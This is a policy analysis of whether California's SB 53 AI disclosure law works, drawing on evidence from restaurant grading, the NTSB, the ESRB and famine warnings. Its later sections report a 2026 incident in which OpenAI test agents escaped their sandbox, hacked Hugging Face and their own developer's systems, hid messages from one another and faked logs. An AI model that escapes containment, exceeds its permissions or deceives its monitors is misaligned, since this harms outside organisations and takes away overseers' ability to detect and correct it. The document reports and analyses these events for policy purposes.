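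*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to scores before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. The illness result was important evidence that hygiene had improved, because inspectors might have raised the scores simply by marking more generously.

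Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the paper appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the illness result in 61 per cent of the adoption debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues had assumed the result was sound. While planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding county, they found that hospital admissions fluctuated so much that even a 20 per cent effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and collected reports of salmonella infections back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which appeared to come mainly from a single egg ranch, had struck the south of the state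 shortly before grading began.

Illness was therefore already falling. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles County and by about 41 per cent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the rest of southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent benefit there. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected the model, the benefit in Los Angeles disappeared.

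In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding of a decline relative to northern and central California. They accepted that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. This is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them, and the decline began well before the first grade card was issued. The Los Angeles data provide little evidence that grading prevented illness.

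Grading may have worked in New York City. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that researchers compared salmonella infections in the city with those in the rest of the state and concluded that the grades had helped. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But higher scores can mislead. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure, says the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 to 83 per cent, but also notes evidence that inspectors became more lenient. A published grade can change how customers, restaurants and inspectors behave without changing the number of people who fall ill.

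### What successful disclosure has in common

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil set out the best-known account of effective disclosure in *Full Disclosure* (2007). In their view, users must receive information they understand when they can act on it, and the company must then notice and respond to what users do. They treated restaurant grading as the model case, and Ho and colleagues note that they relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. The failure of the illness result does not refute their account of how customers and restaurants respond, but it removes the best example of that response reducing harm.

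The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", arguing that most people do not read disclosures, cannot understand them, or have no use for them when making a choice. They did once praise the simplicity of restaurant grades, though they later doubted the 20 per cent figure.

Their criticism is strongest for complicated notices to ordinary consumers. Mine safety records reached investors, who read financial reports as part of their work, and Kesari found larger effects when companies also had to notify regulators or credit agencies. Better presentation can also help ordinary consumers. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones, and that a prominent alert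 on the worst restaurants produced a further 9 per cent fall.

Whether disclosure is compulsory also matters, because companies leave gaps when they have a choice. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, studied a voluntary scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, and found that only 58 per cent of inspections led to an online grade. SB 53's reports are compulsory, but the law meets few of the other conditions.

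### Would frontier AI reporting meet those conditions?

SB 53 doesn't allow anyone to rank AI developers the way a journalist can rank factories by the pounds of a chemical they released. Each company writes its own safety framework and decides which capabilities would count as dangerous, so one developer's "high" risk may be another's "moderate". The annual summary from Cal OES can't be used to compare companies either, because it must be anonymised and aggregated. A state that wanted to use competitive pressure would have to specify common tests, or at least a common scale.

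Common measures would also tempt those being measured to improve their results by being selective. Ho and colleagues cite research on report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards had reduced overall welfare because hospitals became more selective about patients. A developer could similarly run only the tests that its model is likely to pass. Under SB 53 it could do so openly, because the act sets no list of required tests.

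AI disclosure also involves very few companies and events. Los Angeles inspected roughly 20,000 restaurants about twice a year, so a restaurant with a bad grade could soon earn a better one, and customers could see the improvement. Only a handful of companies qualify as large frontier developers. They release models a few times a year and may go a long time without a reportable incident, so outsiders have few occasions to reward or punish them.

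People at risk from AI may also be less able to act on a disclosure themselves. A diner can choose another restaurant, and a bank customer can freeze an account. But the people harmed by a catastrophic AI incident might never have been the developer's customers, and buying a different model would not protect them from someone else's use of the dangerous one. In this respect AI is more like factory pollution, which harms neighbours who do not buy the product. Pressure on polluters came largely through journalists, campaigners and investors. AI has such intermediaries too, and the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI showed that a small watchdog can check a company's conduct against its published promises.

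But intermediaries can use only the information they can see. Under SB 53, the developer's framework and release reports are public, while the incident reports and summaries of internal use, which are likelier to contain bad news, are confidential. None of the four bodies of evidence concerns a law under which companies file confidentially and the public learns little. Kesari's figure for notifying regulators doesn't show that confidential filing works, because the people affected also received a notice in every state. The mining result is more useful for SB 53. It suggests that moving already public information to a place where influential readers will see it may achieve something at little cost.

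### Rare catastrophes

Even a well-designed AI disclosure law would be very hard to evaluate. Suppose California would be expected to have ten serious AI incidents in five years without SB 53, and only five occurred with it. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7 per cent of the time.

Smaller effects would go undetected. A researcher would need to count roughly 4,200 incidents before the law and nearly as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6 per cent reduction, which is about what Romanosky and colleagues found for identity theft. Researchers who study restaurants face a milder version of this problem. Ho and colleagues explain in an earlier summary of their work that a few outbreaks account for the vast majority of hospital admissions, so methods sound enough to avoid false positives cannot detect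 even substantial effects.

A more fundamental difference than measurement is that AI developers may not get the chance to learn from a bad disclosure. Disclosure improves behaviour through repeated reporting, as a company publishes a bad figure, suffers for it and does better next time. A factory could release too much of a chemical in 1988, see the release made public in 1989 and install new equipment in 1990. If an AI developer's first bad figure describes a catastrophe, any improvement will come after the loss that the law was supposed to prevent.

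Disclosure could still help if developers published warning signs that occur more often than disasters. Restaurant hygiene scores work this way, because dirty kitchens are far more common than outbreaks. For AI, equivalents might include harmless escapes from test environments, failures of monitoring software, or the share of tests in which a model exceeds its permissions. SB 53 collects little of this systematically, because most of its incident definition requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. Better numbers might not mean less harm, however. Hygiene scores in Los Angeles rose by 5 per cent, but two decades later there is still no good evidence that fewer people became ill as a result.

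### Disclosure with a regulator in the background

The older disclosure laws were also backed by enforceable safety standards, which SB 53 lacks. Los Angeles published the results of inspections by a health department that enforced minimum standards. Mine owners disclosed citations and orders from inspectors with legal authority over the mine, so an investor who sold shares after an imminent danger order may have been reacting to its cost as much as to the danger. *The impacts of the "right to know"* examines the drinking-water reports that Congress required in 1996, using data from 517 Massachusetts water systems. Those reports told customers about violations of standards that suppliers already had to meet.

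Breach notification is a closer match. Basic state laws punish companies that fail to notify people, often with modest fines. Romanosky and colleagues list maximum civil penalties of $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida. Stronger effects appeared where companies also had to tell a state regulator. Kesari cannot show why with the method used, but emphasises that regulators investigate breaches and recover money for consumers. A company may fear a report to an official with those powers more than a report to an emergency-management office.

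The Toxics Release Inventory had the least regulatory backing, since it gave the EPA no power over the releases companies disclosed. Unlike SB 53's incident reports, it named companies, gave figures in common units and was published annually. But the EPA was enforcing other pollution laws against many of the same factories, so researchers cannot observe what the inventory would have achieved alone.

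## How often are official warnings heeded when the body that warns cannot give orders?

American transport investigators, European financial-risk officials and famine forecasters all issue official warnings that nobody has to obey. Their records help show what early warning achieves without power to act. These bodies are a closer match for Cal OES than company disclosure laws are, because their warnings go mainly to public authorities rather than to customers or investors.

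### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and many serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress created it in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974. The NTSB works out why an accident happened and what should change, but it cannot force regulators, airlines or manufacturers to act. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* states, "We can only make recommendations."

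A recommendation usually starts with a particular fault. In September 2022 a seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal tail was missing a lock ring, which had let a nut unscrew in flight. The NTSB's board members approve each recommendation and address it to whoever is best placed to act, in this case the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), its Canadian counterpart and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part. The NTSB closed three of the recommendations as completed in April 2026, more than three years after the crash, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page.

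Congress gave the recommendations some weight by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to answer them. Under the official text of the US Code on govinfo, the Secretary has 90 days to give a formal written response to each one. The Secretary may accept all of a recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it, but must give a timetable for whatever the department accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the department's progress, and the NTSB sends Congress its comments on that report, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*.

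By September 2025 the NTSB had issued more than 15,600 recommendations and closed 82 per cent of them as acceptable, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Another 7 per cent were still open. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the acceptance rate between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in every year from 1988 to 2008. These rates appear to be cumulative since 1967, so one year's responses barely change them. If recipients had refused all 131 recommendations issued in 2025, the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

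The rate also doesn't measure how long acceptance takes. After an airliner hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the NTSB asked for aviation charts that showed terrain more clearly. That request was resolved only around the end of 2006, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* and AIN's *NTSB* (2007).

Some recommendations are adopted only after another accident. In 1988 a fire broke out in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet approaching Nashville. The plane landed safely, and the NTSB urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type. The FAA declined because it judged the equipment too expensive for the safety it added. In May 1996 a fire in the same type of hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The NTSB listed the missing requirement among the causes, and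 the FAA imposed it in 1998.

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis with Indiana University's Arnolt Center, examined 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB had either judged the FAA's response unacceptable or replaced the recommendation with a new one after a later crash. The analysis combines the two outcomes, so it doesn't show how many crashes the earlier advice would have prevented.

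Urgency and public attention can speed up the response to recommendations. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations with its final report in January 2026. Six months later its chair was still pressing recipients to carry them out (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

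### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole, such as a housing boom that could bring down many banks together. Its warnings identify risks, while its recommendations also propose remedies. The ESRB's *Recommendations* page lists the possible recipients, including member states, the European Commission and national authorities.

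Warnings and recommendations from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) are not binding, but recipients of a recommendation must "act or explain" (ESRB, 2025). They must tell the European Parliament, the Council of the EU, the Commission and the ESRB what they have done, or justify having done nothing. The ESRB then grades the responses. It decides case by case whether to publish a recommendation, partly because publicity can encourage compliance.

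National authorities have largely followed the ESRB's recommendation on how to set the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. On its second assessment, the ESRB graded every recipient fully or largely compliant, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024). That result needs some discounting because these authorities already had the legal power to set the buffer. The heads of national central banks also sit on the ESRB's board, so many recipients had helped to write the advice they followed.

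Warnings about housing drew a more mixed response. In September 2019 the ESRB published warnings to five countries, including Germany and the Czech Republic, Chronicle.lu reported. The Czech Republic then adopted a legal framework for limiting mortgage borrowing, according to the ESRB (2022). In December 2021, more than two years after the warning, the ESRB sent Germany a formal recommendation, which included a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the home. Germany did not have to act or explain why it hadn't until it received that recommendation.

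The duty to explain doesn't guarantee quick action either. In 2016 the ESRB recommended that authorities close gaps in their property market data that prevented them from comparing risks between countries. In February 2025 it was still assessing whether they had done so.

### Famine warnings in Somalia

Famine forecasters watch rainfall, harvests, food prices and child malnutrition, and can often predict a crisis months ahead. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and a United Nations unit both covered Somalia. Between August 2010 and July 2011 they issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors, according to *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012), a study for Chatham House, a London research institute. In March 2011 they warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

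Donors hardly responded to the warnings. When the UN declared famine on 20 July 2011, they had given $309 million to the year's appeal. A month later the total was $625 million, so they had given more in one month than in the previous seven.

The declaration of famine in Somalia came too late for most of the victims. *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis survived, concludes that deaths had probably peaked before it. Experts declare a famine only when at least 20 per cent of the population has effectively no food, at least 30 per cent of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. A declaration therefore confirms a catastrophe already under way. A study published by FEWS NET (2013) estimated that the emergency killed about 258,000 people, 133,000 of them children under five.

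The forecasts were accurate, so the failure lay with the people who received them. *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013) argues that waiting was rational for donor governments. An official who released money early for a famine that never came could be blamed for wasting it, but nobody expected to lose their job for waiting until the forecast was certain. Each of the many donors could also hope that another would pay. Officials who preferred to wait could ask for more data, which Bailey calls an "escape hatch", a term borrowed from earlier researchers.

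Foreign policy gave governments another reason to delay. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the areas at risk, and Western governments were trying to keep aid out of its hands. Under US law, aid workers could face up to 15 years in prison if al Shabaab captured their supplies. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey 2013) reports that funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011. In Bailey's account, the declaration of famine changed governments' incentives because they now faced criticism at home for doing nothing.

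That account may give the declaration too much credit. The Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* (2023) notes that donors found a way around the anti-terrorism restrictions at about the same time, which would have released money anyway. Earlier funding might not have been enough to prevent famine, because the World Food Programme, the UN's main food aid agency, had withdrawn from the area in January 2010 and al Shabaab had then banned it from returning. Bailey acknowledges that some analysts think famine may have been unavoidable without access, though he believes donors and agencies could have done far more to prevent it.

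Donors did respond to a warning in 2017. That January, forecasters, who had no more authority than in 2011, projected another famine in Somalia. Funding rose from $202 million in the four months before the projection to $570 million in the four months after, and famine did not follow. Britain's aid department, DFID, gave money early and encouraged other donors to do the same. The London think tank ODI found that officials were determined to act because they remembered 2011, although it still judged the response late.

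### What separates heeded warnings from ignored ones

| Feature | NTSB | ESRB recommendations | Somalia, 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | Yes | Yes | No single one; donors, agencies and governments all received the bulletins |
| Duty to answer publicly | Yes, for the Secretary of Transportation | Yes, to EU institutions, though the ESRB may keep a recommendation confidential | No |
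| Money or plans released automatically | No | No | No |
| Recipient has its own powers | Usually; the FAA can make binding rules | Usually, though some countries lacked powers over mortgages | Donors controlled the money, but many agencies lacked access |
| Record of accuracy | Long | Hard to judge, because financial crises are rare | Good |

The three bodies work in fields too different for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature, but the accuracy of a warning seems to matter less than one would expect. In 2012, a year after ignoring FEWS NET's correct forecast for Somalia, donors responded quickly to signs of a food crisis in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. FEWS NET expected that crisis to be less severe than some aid agencies and politicians were suggesting. Bailey attributes the donors' speed mainly to collective shame about Somalia.

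Naming a recipient for a warning helps only if the recipient can act. The World Food Programme was formally the "provider of last resort" for food in Somalia, yet it could not enter the area where people were starving. In Luxembourg the obstacle was legal, because a law to permit mortgage limits had been proposed but not adopted, according to Delano. The ESRB had to recommend that Luxembourg create the power before recommending that it use it. The Czech Republic also responded to the 2019 warning by creating a power, so a warning can sometimes lead a government to give itself the authority it lacks.

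Warnings work best when the people in danger can respond by themselves. After US forecasters began using better radar in 1989, the average tornado warning time rose from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes, and Bailey reports that the death rate from tornadoes fell by 45 per cent over the 1990s. People who hear a siren can take shelter without a government's permission. Bailey sees a paradox in famine warnings, which come months ahead and give governments more time to prepare but also more time to delay and pass responsibility to someone else.

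A duty to answer has a more modest effect. It forces a named official to accept or reject a warning, though it did not make the FAA protect cargo holds before the ValuJet crash. It also leaves a record that journalists and legislators can use if a rejection turns out badly. Aid organisations had no such duty in 2011. One of Bailey's interviewees complained of a lack of "paper trails", which made it impossible to establish who had decided not to respond, or whether anyone had.

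Seal and Bailey suggest funds that pay out automatically when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold, so that politicians would not have to decide whether to release the money. Bailey points to African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme designed to pay governments when rainfall falls below a set level. Such funds aren't essential, since the NTSB and the ESRB achieve high compliance without them. They matter most where the obstacle is reluctance to spend money on a disaster that may not happen. They also need a trigger that is hard to dispute, and most dangers are much harder to measure than rainfall.

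### Easy recommendations and famous failures

These records are hard to turn into a general success rate because the counts of successes and failures are both misleading. The NTSB counts a change to a seaplane manual and a new rule for every airliner as one recommendation each, although the manual is far easier to change. It also decides itself which responses are acceptable, and says it does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations.

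Suppose a body issues 80 recommendations that are cheap to carry out and 20 that are expensive, and recipients accept 78 of the cheap ones and 4 of the expensive ones. The acceptance rate is 82 per cent, the same as the NTSB's, even though recipients refused 80 per cent of the expensive recommendations. If the refused ones would have prevented most of the harm, the rate is almost useless as a measure of safety. A body could also raise its rate by making fewer expensive recommendations.

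Studying only disasters produces the opposite error, because it would lead people to conclude that officials always ignore warnings. If one of the 18 refusals in this example precedes a disaster, investigators will write reports about it and the other 17 will get little attention. Successful warnings are also hard to recognise, because when no famine follows, nobody can be sure whether early aid prevented it or the forecast was too pessimistic.

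A fairer test starts with the warnings and then looks at what followed. The Feinstein International Center did this for 16 famine warnings, declarations and similar findings between 2011 and 2022. Eight were warnings about the months ahead, and funding was higher in the four months after the warning than in the four months before it in only three of those cases. Somalia in August 2022 was one of the other five, but funding fell there partly because donors had already responded to a warning that April. The sample is small, and donors set most of their budgets long in advance, but the result is much less encouraging than the 82 per cent figure, though less bleak than Somalia in 2011.

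### Which of these features does AI incident reporting have?

Under SB 53, AI developers send incident reports to Cal OES, which has no authority over their models. The NTSB, by contrast, sends its findings to organisations that can fix the problem. If Cal OES chooses to forward a report, several bodies may receive it at once with none responsible for acting, as happened with the famine bulletins.

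Cal OES does not have to publish a conclusion about the report, and neither the Legislature nor the Governor has to reply to the agency's annual summaries. SB 53 does require large developers to justify changes to their own safety frameworks. This is a weak form of "act or explain", and it applies to the company's promises, not to the state's response. California could require a written reply to each serious report without gaining any power over AI models.

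SB 53 does not release money or start a response plan when a report arrives, although others have proposed such plans for AI. An automatic response would need a clear trigger, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident relies partly on the developer's own judgement.

AI incident reporting also has no record of accuracy yet, and one will be hard to build because reports to Cal OES are confidential. Anyone could compare FEWS NET's forecasts with what later happened in Somalia, but if a developer understates a danger to Cal OES, outsiders may find out only when the harm becomes public.

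## Did the AI incidents of 2026 lead to new law?

Defenders of transparency-only laws expect information about AI dangers to produce stronger laws later. That expectation got an early test in California in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had given a cybersecurity test to hundreds of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. Over about two and a half days, the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers.

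About 700 agents took part in the break-in, according to Mission Local. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's limits without a person directing it to.

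### How the break-in came to light

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attack by an autonomous AI agent system over a weekend. By then the company had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It wrote that its security team had found the anomalous activity internally, but also that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face shut down the attack days before OpenAI linked it to the company's own testing. SB 53's reporting channel played no part in informing the public, which learned about the attack from Hugging Face and about OpenAI's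 role from the company's voluntary announcement.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the same message board, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue. OpenAI conceded in August that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals, Axios reports. The company had complete power to stop its own test and information that might have justified doing so, but that power did not help because nobody who held it recognised the warning.

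If SB 53 had covered the June alert and the May observations, its 15-day deadline would have made a report on the alert due on 12 July, during the weekend of the break-in. A report on the May observations would have been due around the middle of June, about a month before the attack. Even with the earlier report, Cal OES could not have stopped the test, but it could have passed the report to federal officials or asked OpenAI about it.

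### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. No injuries were known, and nothing suggested damage near the billion dollars in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The remaining possible basis for requiring a report was the clause on models that deceive their developer.

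The research organisation METR found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deception. According to KQED, SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion is for evaluations that developers design to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. The state has a better argument under the other condition, that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, because the agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test. The state's reading is defensible, but the law's wording does not settle the matter.

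In July Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but that the work was unfinished because AI keeps evolving. In September he told Mission Local that abandoning SB 1047 had been a mistake, and that he believed it would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to trigger its provisions. Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress, so he had reasons to defend the earlier one. Even if SB 1047 had covered the incident, it might not have prevented it.

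In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". After the hack, two opponents of the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret their position. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

SB 53 missed other events too. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside organisations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) describes nearly 20,000 posts that agents left on that site over several weeks. The letter also quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

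### What OpenAI changed, and what it asked for

OpenAI acted before any government did. It tightened controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research, and promised stronger protections for future training and testing. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that took part in the attack, and invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate.

Some of this restraint was brief. OpenAI was still delaying its next model, Astra, on 26 August but released it eight days later. Senator Blumenthal wrote in his letter that OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that Astra was "less monitorable", which would make a similar incident harder to detect or investigate. By 30 September the company had paused training of its latest models while it reviewed incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions on federal government websites (photo caption in Ortutay,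 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI developer to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

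That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in closely. It might not cover agents that escape a test and leave messages on a public website, or agents that break into their own developer's systems. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

The request may also have served OpenAI commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an outside expert who thought new rules could hinder competitors. OpenAI said its own safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already paid for safeguards loses little from a law that makes its rivals pay too. The proposal could still be good, but OpenAI's support for it is weak evidence that the industry as a whole had changed its position.

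### Two laws and an executive order

The California Legislature gave final approval to SB 813 on 30 August, ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September together with AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, outside bodies with the expertise to assess the safety of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

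Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety. California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* directs state agencies and creates no enforceable duties for AI developers. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet. It also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to advise on at least four possible changes to state law:

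- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
- requiring independent checks of the safety documents that developers already file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing tests of whether it works;
- extending the definition of a critical safety incident to a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those that developers had recently reported.

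The last of these would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in had exposed. But Newsom was asking whether the change was feasible, and he could not amend SB 53 by executive order.

### Recommendations, promises and new bills

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) names four members of the expert group that advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. The agency recommended the testing, reporting and shutdown measures that Newsom announced, as well as a power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors, which his order had not mentioned.

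Newsom had little time left to act on the advice because his term was due to end in early January. Some supporters urged him to call the Legislature back for a special session. He said he was "ready to go" but needed legislative leaders to agree (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that at the start of December he was planning another executive order, which would let agencies prepare to carry out new AI rules before lawmakers had passed them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the recommendations a starting point and pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office.

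California lawmakers introduced a group of AI safety bills on 7 December. One, from Senator Josh Becker, would add transparency requirements and limit the computing resources that organisations can use (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Becker presented it with Attorney General Rob Bonta, who three weeks earlier had sued OpenAI over the hack. The wider package would require emergency shutdown plans and temporarily ban self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Another proposal would put safety auditors inside AI companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026), an idea that was also in Newsom's September order.

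| Step | Kind of action | Position on 8 December 2026 | New duty on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Enacted, 9 September | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No; the framework is voluntary |
| AB 1405 | Enacted, 9 September | State agencies still have to set up the registry | No; its standards apply to auditors |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Ordered, 18 September | Recommendations delivered; other deadlines fall in 2027 | No; it directs state agencies |
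| Expert recommendations | Recommended, 18 November | Need legislation | No |
| Becerra's pledge | Promised, November | He takes office in January | No |
| AI safety bills | Introduced, 7 December | Session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027 | Only if they become law |

Almost five months after OpenAI's disclosure, California still had no new law requiring a developer to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

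### Would the new laws have passed anyway?

SB 813 and AB 1405 were well under way before the public knew about the break-in. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, records that the Senate had already passed the bill by 31 votes to 7. Lawmakers had introduced AB 1405 in 2025.

Before SB 813 and AB 1405, California lawmakers had repeatedly proposed mandatory audits of AI systems, but none of the proposals had become law. Business groups objected that the state had no standards for who could audit an AI system or how. The two bills were meant to supply those standards.

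Pressure for stricter rules had also been building elsewhere. Illinois's legislature passed its audit requirement in May. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. The same month, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft federal bill that would license verification organisations much like California's.

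The break-in may still have helped the bills pass. On 1 July AB 1405 was in the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where bills with significant costs are held and often fail. SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 became law. Newsom could have vetoed either bill, as he had vetoed SB 1047. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, linked its signing to that week's warnings about AI. But alarm did not make the bill stricter. The July text would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The enacted version gives that work to an existing agency, and both versions were voluntary.

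The evidence that the incidents prompted action is much stronger for the executive order. Newsom's stated reasons include AI agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The November recommendations responded to that order, and Becerra's pledge responded to the recommendations. The incidents most clearly caused these steps, none of which had created law by December. The laws that did pass were mostly already in progress before the incidents.

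Newsom's reasons for the order included the Hugging Face break-in, apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and calls from within the industry for slower development. Ortutay's timeline lists incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. In July KQED had cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean they had no incidents to report, and both companies had disclosed some by the end of September. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led other developers to check their records or speak up, though they might have done so anyway. Once several companies had reported similar failures, lawmakers could no longer treat the break-in as one company's mistake.

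Public warnings from AI researchers added to the pressure. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown. In September, three Anthropic researchers said AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. These warnings came in the same weeks that the bills and the executive order were signed, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the incidents.

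### Did SB 53 make the later steps easier?

SB 53 gave lawmakers specific provisions to fix. Three of the four changes in Newsom's order use its category of large frontier developers, its required safety documents or its definition of a critical safety incident. The fourth, the kill switch, comes from the vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 also set a reporting threshold, so an Assembly committee could ask officials whether the hack had met it. The committee got an answer less than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois, so an improved definition in California might spread as well.

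Officials in 15 states without a law like SB 53 reacted just as quickly, however. On 3 August their attorneys general (2026), including those of Alabama, Texas and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. Alabama's attorney general followed the letter with a subpoena later that month. Publicity was evidently enough to start an investigation. SB 53 is more likely to give California an advantage in 2027, when it can amend an existing statute and other states would have to write one.

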